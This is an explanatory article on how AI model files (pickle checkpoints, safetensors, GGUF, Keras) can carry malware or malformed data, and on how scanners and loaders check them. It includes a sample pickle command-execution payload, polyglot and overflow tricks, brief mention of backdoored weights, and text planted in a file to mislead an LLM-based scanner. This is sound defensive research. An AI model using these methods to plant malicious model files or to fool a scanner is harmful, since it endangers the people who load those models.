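# Checkable file formats for AI model weights and inference code

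## What a model file contains and how loading it can go wrong

Developers share trained AI models as files. To run a model on their own machine, a person downloads the files, usually from a public site, and opens them with a program that rebuilds the model in memory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 on the largest of these sites, the Hugging Face Hub. Anyone can open an account on the Hub and upload a model.

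Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) warns developers that model files are dangerous because it is hard to verify that their contents are safe. A checkable file format is meant to remove that difficulty by using a layout so simple that a short program can establish what a file contains, and whether it obeys the format's rules, before any other program uses it. Web browsers already do this with WebAssembly, a format for program code, which they can check in one pass while the code is still downloading. Formats for AI models were designed less carefully, and some let a file run any program its author chooses.

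### The parts of a model artifact

A model artifact is everything a developer distributes so that other people can run a model. One example, *tinyLM-8M-exp* by the Hub user User01110, is a 32.8 MB repository, small enough to go through file by file.

| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 32.5 MB | the weights |
| tokenizer.json | 266 kB | rules for cutting text into tokens, the numbered pieces a language model works on |
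| modeling_tinyqwen3_novelty.py | 9.51 kB | Python code for the model's calculation |
| README.md | 3.62 kB | a description for human readers |
| .gitattributes | 1.52 kB | housekeeping for the version-control system |
| config.json | 844 bytes | settings of the model |
| tokenizer_config.json | 442 bytes | settings of the tokenizer |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they make up 99 percent of the download. The "8M" in the name presumably means eight million weights, which at four bytes each would be about the right size. The only file that is openly a program accounts for roughly one byte in 3,400.

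The repository lacks a chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the text a language model reads. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B*, a larger model, has one in a separate 5.6 kB file. In GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a home computer, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

Wu (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, explains that config.json and the weights define a model only in combination with the code that reads them. The configuration gives sizes and a model type, such as "llama", but no calculation. The tensor names are conventions that have no meaning apart from that code. For well-known designs, the code is already on the user's machine as part of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which uses the model type to look up the right piece.

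The code for a new model design often comes from the same stranger as the weights. *Getting a custom PyTorch LLM onto the Hugging Face Hub* (2026) describes one such case. The model's config.json has an auto_map entry that names Python classes in the repository, and a user must set the trust_remote_code option to load the model. The library then fetches three Python files, the largest about 5 kB, prints a reminder to check them for malicious additions, and runs them. The weights come to 702 MB, and their format makes little difference to security once the user has agreed to run the author's Python.

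### From bytes to a working model

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension, a table has two, and a stack of tables has three. A file stores a tensor as a run of bytes. To turn those bytes back into an array, a program needs the element type (what kind of number each element is, and so how many bytes it takes), the shape (the length of each dimension) and the offsets (where the run begins and ends).

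The documentation of Hugging Face's *safetensors*, a format that stores only tensors, has an example entry with element type F16, a 16-bit number, and shape [1, 16, 256]. The arithmetic is short:

end − begin = (1 × 16 × 256) × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes

If the offsets in the file enclose any other number of bytes, the entry is wrong, and a program can detect this without reading the weights. Most useful checks on model files are about this simple. Formats differ in whether they make these checks possible and whether any software performs them.

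Deserialization turns a file's bytes back into objects in memory, and the program that does this for a model is called the loader. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) say that a loader deserializes the artifact, resolves the model's components (finds the code that each name in the file refers to) and reconstructs the objects. Resolving needs particular care because the file's contents influence which code runs at that step.

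*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes code-based formats, which store program objects directly, from data-based formats, which store a description of the model in plain notation and are considered safer. The paper reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that advertise safer loading because they use data-based formats. All six flaws let an attacker run code on the user's machine. In several cases, the loader took the name of a function from the file and called that function. The paper concludes that no file format can guarantee safe loading.

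That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. Keras and Skops both try to store a whole model, including its structure, so their loaders have a lot to resolve. The researchers criticize weights-only files for a different reason. They consider these files fairly safe in themselves, but the user still has to trust whoever supplies the model's code. So a format can offer stronger guarantees when its loader has less to do, but those guarantees cover less of the artifact.

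### The attacker, and five kinds of harm

This section considers the attacker that Digregorio and colleagues define in the 2025 study, who can create, modify and distribute any model artifact, through a public repository or by sending it directly to the victim. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its software, its settings or the options the victim loads the model with. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) note in *Models Are Codes* that attackers can appear reputable by using leaked passwords to publish from trusted accounts, or by re-registering abandoned names that users still associate with a known organisation. They can also publish something harmless and change it after people have started to rely on it. In the 2025 study the attacker wants to run code on the victim's machine, but the same capabilities also allow other kinds of damage.

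Running code is still the most direct harm. A pickle file, Python's own format for saving objects, can do this without exploiting a flaw, because it is a sequence of instructions that the loader carries out. The auto_map entry can also cause code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found repositories whose configuration pointed to password-stealing Python files, which ran before the loader had read any weights. One of the repositories contained no weights. Such cases are rare. Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models for over three months and found 91 malicious ones.

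A file with no code in it can still break the loader. In milder cases, the loader runs out of memory. *CVE-2026-0897 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one such flaw in Keras, in which a weights file gives an extremely large shape for one of its arrays, the loader tries to allocate memory for it, and the program crashes. In Corgea's *Keras vulnerable to DoS via Malicious .keras Model*, the shape is 50,000,000 by 50,000,000, which would need ten petabytes of memory at four bytes per number, while the file itself is 100 to 400 kB.

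Loading errors are serious when they corrupt memory. A loader that uses a length or position from the file without checking it may write past the end of the memory it reserved (a buffer overflow). A different mistake may cause it to keep using memory it has already released (a use-after-free). Either mistake can let a skilled attacker take control of the program, so loading a file may run code even if its format has no place for code. Zhao and colleagues class the array files of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, as secure, but attach a warning about buffer overflows. Hugging Face points to a history of use-after-free flaws in HDF5, a general scientific data format that Keras uses for weights. It puts the HDF5 software at 210,000 lines of code, which is more than a user would read before opening a file.

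A model file can also cause harm when two programs read it as having different contents, which is called a parser differential. The program that checks a model is often not the one that loads it, so a scanner can approve one set of contents while the user gets another. For example, a file's index might list the same tensor name twice, with different offsets. One program may keep the first entry and another the last, so they load different weights without either reporting an error. The safetensors rules forbid duplicate names, but Hugging Face notes that some parsers may not respect this rule.

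*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP-reading programs written in 19 programming languages and found that almost every pair would interpret the contents of some archive differently. The paper attributes this to an imprecise ZIP specification. The Keras format has the same problem because it is a ZIP archive with a configuration file inside.

A polyglot file is valid in two formats at once, so two programs can read it differently. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration in which one file opened as a PDF of a bank transfer and, with a different file extension, as an image of the same transfer for a much larger sum. A digital signature on the first was also valid for the second because the bytes were the same. Malware scanners have trouble with these files because they usually identify a file's format first and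 then look only for threats specific to that format.

A model file can also carry hidden data. Trailing bytes come after the end of the content as the format defines it, and many loaders never read them. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, a Hong Kong news report on Düzgün's scan, compares such a loader to a reader who stops at the last page and ignores whatever is glued to the back cover. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, two of which had a remote-control program for Windows after the last tensor. Data can also be hidden in gaps between tensors. The model works normally, and the hidden payload does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. Koch and colleagues would therefore not count every such file as a polyglot, because extra bytes that only another piece of malware can interpret do not form a second valid file.

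The last kind of harm can come from a well-formed file that contains no extra bytes and that every program reads the same way. The model misbehaves because someone trained it to. The standard example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hugging Face states that the safetensors rules allow even entries that are not valid numbers, and a backdoor consists entirely of valid ones. Digregorio and colleagues deliberately leave such attacks out of their 2026 paper. Their tool monitors what a model does to the computer it runs on, and a model that gives bad answers does nothing unusual to the computer.

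Chat templates fit this scheme badly. A malicious template can make a sound model misbehave by changing its input text, much as bad weights would. But the template is a few kilobytes of readable text, so a person or program can at least inspect it.

### Checking before use

A static check tests a file without running anything it contains. Some static checks search for known signs of an attack, such as the names of dangerous functions. These searches can miss even publicly known flaws. Digregorio and colleagues show that some scanners on the Hub still missed one of the Keras flaws weeks after its disclosure. Other static checks, such as comparing a tensor's shape with its offsets, reject whatever the format does not allow. They require no knowledge of attacks and can block tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but they are only as good as the format is strict, and they cannot reject malicious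 code if the format permits arbitrary Python.

Single-pass validation checks that a file is well formed by reading it once from start to end. For example, a program could read an index at the front of a file, add up the tensor sizes listed there, count the bytes that follow, and reject the file if the totals differ. The *WebAssembly Specification* (2019), from the web standards body W3C, makes it a design goal that programs can decode, validate and compile code "in a fast single pass".

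With streaming loading, a program checks and uses the first parts of a file before the rest has arrived. W3C lists this as a goal, with work beginning "before all data has been seen". If a 702 MB weights file starts with its index, the program could detect a bad index and stop the download after a few kilobytes. But some faults, such as trailing bytes, show up only at the end, when the program may already have used the first tensors, so a careful streaming loader has to be able to discard what it has built.

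Lazy loading uses an index to read only the tensors that are needed. When eight graphics processors share a large model, each can fetch its own portion and skip the rest. Hugging Face reports that this cut the loading time of BLOOM, a large language model, from ten minutes to 45 seconds. If the index must account for every byte, a lazy loader can detect gaps in the data or extra bytes at the end without reading the whole file, using only the index and the file's length.

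None of these methods involves running the model or judging its author. For each format in use, the question is therefore which of the five harms we can rule out by checking a file's bytes before anything runs.

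## Pickle checkpoints, where the file is a program

Checking the bytes of a pickle file before loading it rules out almost none of the five harms. PyTorch, the main library for building AI models, uses pickle to save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights. A short program can confirm that the instructions in a pickle file are well formed, but their safety depends on which functions they call. By default, they can call almost any function on the user's computer.

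Pickle is becoming less common, but slowly. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9 percent of Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3 percent. The second figure is probably lower because most new models come in other formats, chiefly safetensors, while people keep downloading the old pickle files. Even among the new repositories, one pickle model from OpenAI has 7.2 million downloads a month.

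### A small machine that can call functions

Comments in Python's source code, in a copy hosted by Chromium, describe a pickle as a program for a very simple virtual machine. Its instructions add objects to a stack or remove them, and can save objects in a memo for later use. The machine runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the loaded object. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

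Plain data needs only simple instructions. For example, Python pickles the pair (1, 2) as an 18-byte program with seven instructions. One pushes the number 1 onto a stack, the next pushes 2, another replaces them with a pair, and STOP ends the program. The other three do housekeeping, such as giving the version of the format.

Models also contain objects that pickle has no special instructions for, such as the layers and tensors that PyTorch defines. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, explains that a class can handle this with a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and some arguments. The file stores the arguments and the function's name. During loading, the machine imports the function by that name and calls it. The function's code comes from the user's own Python installation rather than the file. This makes an attacker's job easier, because Python already has functions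 that run shell commands or open network connections, and a malicious file only has to name one.

The documentation includes a harmless example, 35 bytes long, that prints a greeting:

| Bytes | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system`, each ending in a line break | GLOBAL | imports the function `os.system`, which runs a shell command | the function |
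| `(` | MARK | places a marker | the function, the marker |
| `S`, then `'echo hello world'` and a line break | STRING | pushes the text | the function, the marker, the text |
| `t` | TUPLE | gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments | the function, the arguments |
| `R` | REDUCE | calls the function with the arguments | 0 |
| `.` | STOP | returns the top of the stack | empty |

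The greeting appears at the REDUCE step, before loading finishes. The user gets the 0, the shell's code for success, instead of a model. A program that inspected the loaded object would detect the problem only after the command had run. The six steps would be the same if the command were destructive.

Early versions of Python tried to limit which classes and functions a pickle could use, but version 2.3 dropped those checks. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safe loading, and no use of pickle seemed to justify the effort. The documentation now tells users never to load a pickle from an untrusted source, a warning that applies to nearly everyone who downloads a model from a stranger.

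### Why inspection is hard

Python's *pickletools* lists the instructions without running them. One pass over the stream is enough because the machine has no loops or branches. A verifier proposed in the source comments would check exhaustively that a pickle is well-formed, and the greeting example would pass. The machine is simple because the ordinary Python functions it calls do the complicated work, and they can loop, branch and use the network.

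A scanner has to determine what a call would do, and the function's name is often not enough. Python's built-in `getattr`, for example, fetches part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly. Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in the pickle models they examined, but they checked the arguments and found no malicious use. Models made with YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition software, use `getattr` to reconnect a detection layer. Flagging every use therefore raises thousands of false alarms, but a scanner that ignores the function could miss an attack.

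Some calls also depend on earlier instructions in the stream. Qin and colleagues built two test files in which one instruction changes what a later instruction refers to. Protect AI's scanner, ModelScan, read both files to the end and reported nothing.

The scanner also has to find the right instructions. PyTorch checkpoints are usually ZIP archives with a pickle stream inside, but PyTorch can load other archive formats too. Scanners unpack these files with their own code, which does not always extract the same streams that PyTorch's loader would read. This mismatch is called a parser differential, and attackers can create one on purpose. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven such files from earlier research, and none of the scanners could analyse any of them.

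Pickle allows trailing bytes as well. Python ignores anything after the STOP instruction, so a file can carry a second stream that an ordinary load never reaches. One malicious file in Kellas and colleagues' collection had several STOP instructions. ModelScan stopped at the first and missed the harmful part. An ordinary load would not have run that part either, but another malicious pickle could have.

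### Two test sets

Most of the error rates below come from two collections of real files. Kellas and colleagues gathered 252 benign models, made with 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones. Scanners had identified 82 of the malicious files on the Hub, and the researchers built the other two to get past them.

Qin and colleagues reused all 336 files and added 715 more to make a benchmark called PickleBench. They found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious was harmless. With that correction, PickleBench has 959 benign models and 92 malicious ones. Because of the overlap, the two sets of results are not independent.

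| Defence | How it decides | Tested by | Malicious models missed | Benign models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | list of forbidden functions | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | loads the file and watches for certain system calls | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |
| weights_only | fixed list of allowed functions | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% |
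| PickleBall | separate allowed list for each library | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | list of forbidden functions | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | forbidden and allowed lists | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | short list of allowed functions | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | a language model judges how the file uses each function | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |

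### Lists of forbidden functions

ModelScan compares the functions named in a file with a list of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious files it missed. Five used functions that were not on the list, three fetched their harmful part from elsewhere during loading, and the ninth was the file with several STOP instructions. A longer list would catch some of these, but Python has a practically endless supply of functions, and an attacker can test a file against a public scanner before uploading it.

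Qin and colleagues calculated the PickleBench error rates only from the files each scanner managed to analyse. ModelScan analysed 833 of the 1,051 files. Its 8.4 percent miss rate is seven of the 83 malicious files it analysed, so it caught 76 of the 92 malicious models. If a hub let through every file its scanner could not read, the other 16 would reach users. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it could read, but it could not read the seven with the unusual packaging.

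PickleScan's weakness is false alarms. Qin and colleagues collected the Hub's verdicts on 8,859 recent pickle files from popular repositories. The Hub labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers checked the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`. A user who has seen a few such warnings on well-known models may reasonably start to ignore them.

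Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, flags almost every real model because by default it accepts only a few of Python's built-in functions, and real models almost always need functions from a machine-learning library too. ModelTracer has no false alarms in the table, but it missed 40 of the 84 malicious files because it does not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. It also has to load a file to check it, which is unsafe on a user's own machine, so Qin and colleagues left it out of their tests.

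### PyTorch's restricted mode

A restricted loader blocks every function or class that is not on a list of allowed ones, rather than trying to recognise attacks. Whenever a pickle names a function or class, Python's loader calls a method named `find_class`, which a developer can replace with one that checks the name first. The Python documentation includes a version that allows only five harmless built-in classes and rejects the greeting example before anything runs.

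PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only`, applies the same idea with a list suited to PyTorch's own models. PyTorch added it as an option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 files in the malicious set (including one that later turned out to be harmless) and loaded 157 of the 252 benign ones (62.3 percent).

The restricted mode loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, which were the text-analysis library flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO. These four save objects of their own classes, which are not on PyTorch's list. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models the researchers collected. In a broader survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, they found that 15.4 percent had at least one model the restricted mode would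 not load.

A user can add functions to the allowed list, but has to work out alone which additions are safe. Library developers can take the simpler option of turning off the default protection for their users. Flair's loading function does this, so anyone who follows the instructions for a flair model runs an unrestricted pickle, possibly without knowing it.

The restricted mode has also had a serious flaw. According to *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, a model file could run an attacker's commands even with `weights_only` switched on. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6, the same release that made the restricted mode the default.

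Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the report by Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw. Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described loading with `weights_only` as safe, so careful users were relying on the setting that failed. People who run an older version have neither the fix nor the safe default. An allowlist is a good design, but the software that enforces it can contain mistakes, and nothing in the pickle format limits the damage when it does.

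### PickleBall: a list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make allowed lists fit more models. It derives a separate list for each library from the library's source code.

The analysis starts from the class of model that the library is supposed to load. If a class defines its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows the file to call the function that the method returns, then examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it allows the file to import the class, then examines the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes. It continues until it finds no new classes. The result is a long list of names a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call.

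A modified version of the pickle module then enforces both lists during loading. When a file names something not on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object, and an error occurs only if something tries to use the dummy. Many benign models contain leftover records from training that aren't needed to run them. Twelve of the flair models loaded correctly only because of this tolerance.

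Kellas and colleagues counted a model as loaded only if it also gave the same output on a test input as under ordinary pickle. By that standard, PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models (79.8 percent). It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of the 14 PyAnnote models, while PyTorch's restricted mode loaded none of these. It loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mainly because YOLO files refer to the same classes under inconsistent names. Two speech models that loaded in PyTorch's restricted mode failed under PickleBall because they load a second pickle while running.

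Building a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added 1.75 percent to the median loading time. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could handle it.

PickleBall also blocked the whole malicious set, but this is limited evidence of its security, because the malicious files called functions that have no place in any model and none was designed to get around PickleBall's lists. Those lists permit far more than some models use. Models from the library sentence_transformers import five different names and call two functions, while PickleBall permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls. An attacker might be able to do damage by combining permitted functions in an unexpected way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave open whether one is possible. Their work does not cover files that only crash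 the loader or backdoors in the weights.

### DITTO: judging the calls in context

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues introduced DITTO, a scanner designed around the difficulties of finding the right stream and judging the calls in it.

DITTO finds the stream by starting the framework's normal loading function, which unpacks the file, and intercepting the stream just before the pickle machine would run it. DITTO then steps through the instructions itself. Wherever the stream would import a function, call it or change an existing object, DITTO records the step instead of carrying it out and puts a placeholder on the stack. It analysed all 1,051 files in PickleBench this way, including the seven that the other scanners failed on. The framework still has to open the untrusted archive, though, so a file that exploits a bug in the unpacking code could presumably harm DITTO as well.

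Most of the record is routine, so DITTO keeps only the steps connected to functions outside PyTorch's allowed list, which shortens the text by 89 percent on average. A language model then checks whether the remaining calls look like the normal rebuilding of a model. For one malicious file, DITTO kept two of the record's 258 steps: the import of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and the call that passed it the attacker's text. Shortening the record also improved accuracy. False alarms rose from seven to 50 when the researchers sent the full record.

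With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in each of three runs and wrongly flagged an average of about seven benign ones per run. It took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took about 0.2 seconds. In seven of the 20 false alarms, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour, but it still classified the file as malicious.

The choice of language model makes a large difference. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes on PickleBench, while GPT-4.1-nano passed 24 of the 92 malicious files as safe. Those 24 were demonstrations that ran commands chosen by the file's author, though the commands did things like print a message and were arguably harmless in practice.

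An attacker can also include text addressed to the language model in the file. Qin and colleagues tried this with one file, and DITTO still flagged it, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. One test is weak evidence that a scanner will withstand attackers who can keep trying until something works. Any scanner that has to judge intent has this problem in some form, but no such judgement is needed for a format that has no way to call functions.

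### Malicious and flagged models on the Hub

Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models in 2024, of which 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 were Keras models. Some of the 91 gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and others stole information. Several were experiments by security researchers that did no direct harm. One account had uploaded ten models labelled as research, with warnings not to download them, but they still connected to outside servers when loaded.

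The same study found about 363,000 pickle-based models on the Hub, so roughly one in 4,800 was known to be malicious, compared with about one in 11 in PickleBench. If DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7 percent held across the whole Hub, it would flag about 2,500 benign models to catch those 76, or about 33 false alarms for each real one. ModelScan, at 4.9 percent, would produce more than 200 for each. This calculation is rough because the true number of malicious models is unknown and PickleBench is not a random sample, but it suggests that people would have many false alarms to check even with a very accurate scanner.

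Warnings on the Hub also tend not to follow models when people reuse them elsewhere. Nguyen, Le and Babar searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, October 2026). They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 code repositories. They also found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones, and 1,239 web applications on the Hub that referred to them.

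A flagged file may be harmless. Ultralytics/YOLO11 has 100 fine-tuned descendants, the most of any flagged model. Qin and colleagues examined a model from that repository and judged it benign, although ModelScan and two other scanners had flagged it. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The study therefore shows how far flagged files spread, but provides much less evidence of how many users are in danger.

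Nguyen and colleagues also checked how developers load these models. In a sample of 1,156 Python files, they found 533 places where code loaded, without adequate protection, a model flagged for unsafe deserialization. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these, and the developer had left out a safeguard or switched it off in the other 261. They count a PyTorch load as unprotected if the code does not mention `weights_only`, but PyTorch has used its restricted mode by default since version 2.6, so some of the 261 are dangerous only with older versions. None of the recurring patterns they found included code that verified where a model came from or whether its file had changed.

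Their main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database lists it as able to run code when loaded. There are 594 references to it across 449 code repositories, and 82 web applications on the Hub use it. Other developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it. Four of those have moved to safetensors, and the rest still use the original format.

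## Safetensors and the checks its loader makes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains only named tensors and a little text, so a checker has no function calls to judge. The loader's checks are mostly arithmetic, and a short loop can check the main rule.

### The byte layout

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the reference loader, divides a file into three parts.

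| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | a whole number, N |
| Header | N bytes, at most 100 million | a list of the tensors, in JSON, a common text notation for structured data |
| Data | the rest of the file | the tensors' raw bytes, one after another |

For each tensor, the header gives a name, an element type, a shape and two offsets, measured from the start of the data rather than of the file. The limit on N prevents an attacker from making the loader parse gigabytes of text.

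The element type must be one of the 20 listed in *tensor.rs*, the source file that contains the loader's checks. They range from F64, which takes 64 bits, down to F4, which takes 4. A tensor's name is only a label, and the loader doesn't use it to find code to run. The header can also have a `__metadata__` entry that maps strings to strings. The loader keeps these strings without interpreting them.

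As an example, take a layer that scores a 28-by-28-pixel image against the ten digits. It could have a table of 10 × 784 weights, called A, and a list of ten numbers to add to the scores, called b. With four-byte numbers, the header would be:

```
{"A":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10,784],"data_offsets":[0,31360]},
"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10],"data_offsets":[31360,31400]}}
```

Without the line break, this text is 125 bytes long. The reference library adds three spaces to reach a multiple of eight, so N is 128. The whole file is 8 + 128 + 31,400 = 31,536 bytes long.

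### The validation rule

The loader first checks that N is within the limit, that the file is long enough to contain the header, and that the header is valid JSON with the expected fields. It then sorts the tensors by their offsets and runs this loop, given here in simplified form:

```
start = 0
for each tensor, with offsets begin and end:
    reject unless begin = start and end ≥ begin
    size = product of the shape × element size
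    reject if that multiplication overflows
    reject unless end − begin = size
    start = end
reject unless 8 + N + start = length of the file
```

In the example, A begins at 0, as it should. Its size is 10 × 784 × 4 = 31,360 bytes, which matches its offsets. The next tensor begins at 31,360, as it must, and its size is 10 × 4 = 40 bytes, which brings the total to 31,400. Adding the header and the eight bytes before it gives 31,536, the length of the file, so the loader accepts it.

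If someone adds one byte to the end of the file, the loop still succeeds because the header has not changed, but the file is now 31,537 bytes long and fails the last comparison. *tensor.rs* includes a test of this kind, and another with two bytes missing. A file with malware after the last tensor, like the GGUF files that Düzgün found, would fail the same comparison.

The loader rejects overlapping tensors earlier, at the first line of the loop, which also rejects gaps between tensors. For example, if the header gave b the offsets 31,356 and 31,396, b would still be 40 bytes long, but it would begin four bytes before the end of A. The rule against overlaps also limits memory use. Without it, a thousand entries could all refer to the same gigabyte of data, and a loader that copied each one would need a terabyte. Hugging Face says that loading a file should therefore never take more memory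 than the size of the file.

The overflow check catches shapes whose element count is too large for 64 bits. Suppose the header gives b the shape [2, 9,223,372,036,854,775,813]. The product is 2⁶⁴ + 10, but the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Ordinary computer multiplication drops the excess and returns 10. Ten elements of four bytes make 40 bytes, which matches the offsets. A loader without this check would accept the file, and any later code that relied on the shape could run far past the end of the 40 bytes. The reference loader uses multiplication that reports overflow, and rejects the file.

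All these checks need only the header and the file's length. Putting the header first makes files harder to write, but it lets a program run the loop before it has any weights. The function that contains the loop is 38 lines long. Hugging Face says the whole library is about 400 lines, but that figure looks out of date because *tensor.rs* alone has 889 lines, including comments, before its tests begin. A separate library parses the JSON. The code is still short enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

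### What the loop leaves open

The ban on holes in the data stops simple polyglot files, in which an attacker appends a second file to the first. It does not stop all polyglot files, although Hugging Face states that it prevents them. A tensor can contain any bytes, and ZIP programs generally accept other data in front of an archive, so an attacker could declare a tensor whose contents are a ZIP archive. That tensor would appear in the header with a name and a size, and a program that checks the header against the model's design could reject it. The `__metadata__` strings can also carry data unrelated to the model.

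The loader limits the header's length but not the number of tensors it lists. An empty tensor needs fewer than 60 bytes of header and no data, so a header of the maximum size could list more than a million of them. Loading such a file would waste some time and memory, but far less than loading the Keras file that called for ten petabytes.

The documentation requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the reference loader doesn't enforce this rule. The check is commented out in *tensor.rs*, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, which a release list kept by CERN dates to October 2023. The loader therefore still accepts headers that begin with spaces, while another loader that follows the documentation would reject them.

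### The 2023 audit

Until 2023, the loop lacked its last check, which compares the tensors with the length of the file. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, had hired Trail of Bits to review the library before more people depended on it. Two consultants spent the week of March 20 on the review. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity.

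| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response by April 26, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The loader does not compare offsets with the amount of data | medium | added the check |
| Size calculations can overflow | medium | added the check |
| Too few tests use hostile input | medium | added tests and checks |
| A program can request a slice that lies outside a tensor | low | added the check |
| Parsers disagree about unclear JSON, such as duplicate keys | low | wrote down the rule |
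| The Python package accepts outdated versions of other software | low | specified versions |
| The loader accepts zero-sized tensors | informational | banned them, then withdrew the ban |
| Saving a file could crash if the JSON step failed | informational | added error handling |
| The loader does not check for values such as infinity | informational | documented the behaviour |
| The script that converts PyTorch files loads pickle without restrictions | undetermined | added a warning and a confirmation step |

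The loader already checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended. But because it ignored everything after the last tensor, an attacker could append a complete second file. Dahlgren and colleagues built four polyglots this way, each combining a safetensors file with a Keras model, a PDF, a ZIP archive or a TFRecords file (a data format from Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow). They hid all four in their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive. The Keras example is the most worrying for model users, because one program could load a sound model from the file while another loaded a backdoored one.

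The old loader also accepted files that contained too little data, then crashed when a program tried to read a missing tensor. The overflow caused a similar crash. These mistakes caused crashes rather than corrupted memory because Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that by default stops a program when it tries to read outside an array. The auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak.

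Duplicate keys were a problem for other loaders. The JSON parser in the reference library rejected a header that listed the same name twice, according to Dahlgren and colleagues, but most parsers accept one. Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while a popular Go parser keeps the first. An existing independent Python loader for safetensors accepted duplicates without a warning. The validation loop doesn't solve this, because an attacker can arrange the entries so that they account for every byte whichever duplicate the parser keeps.

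Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, but for three of them, Hugging Face had only added documentation or a warning. For example, the rule against duplicate names still depends on the JSON library, and *tensor.rs* has no check or test for duplicates.

The warning on the conversion script did not end the problem either. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2024 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how to hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service. The attack used the same weakness, since the service had to load the old pickle file to convert it.

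The tenth finding remained open because of compatibility. Hugging Face banned zero-sized tensors, but then discovered that PyTorch and other libraries produce them in ordinary models. It withdrew the ban, which was reasonable because the ban would have blocked legitimate files to prevent a minor ambiguity. The documentation now requires loaders to accept such tensors, which settles the ambiguity almost as well as the ban would have.

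EleutherAI announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The title was fair about the risk of running malicious code, which was the reason for replacing pickle, but generous otherwise. The auditors had worked for a fixed time, said their list of findings might be incomplete, and wanted changes to the format itself before more people adopted it.

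### The advice to replace JSON

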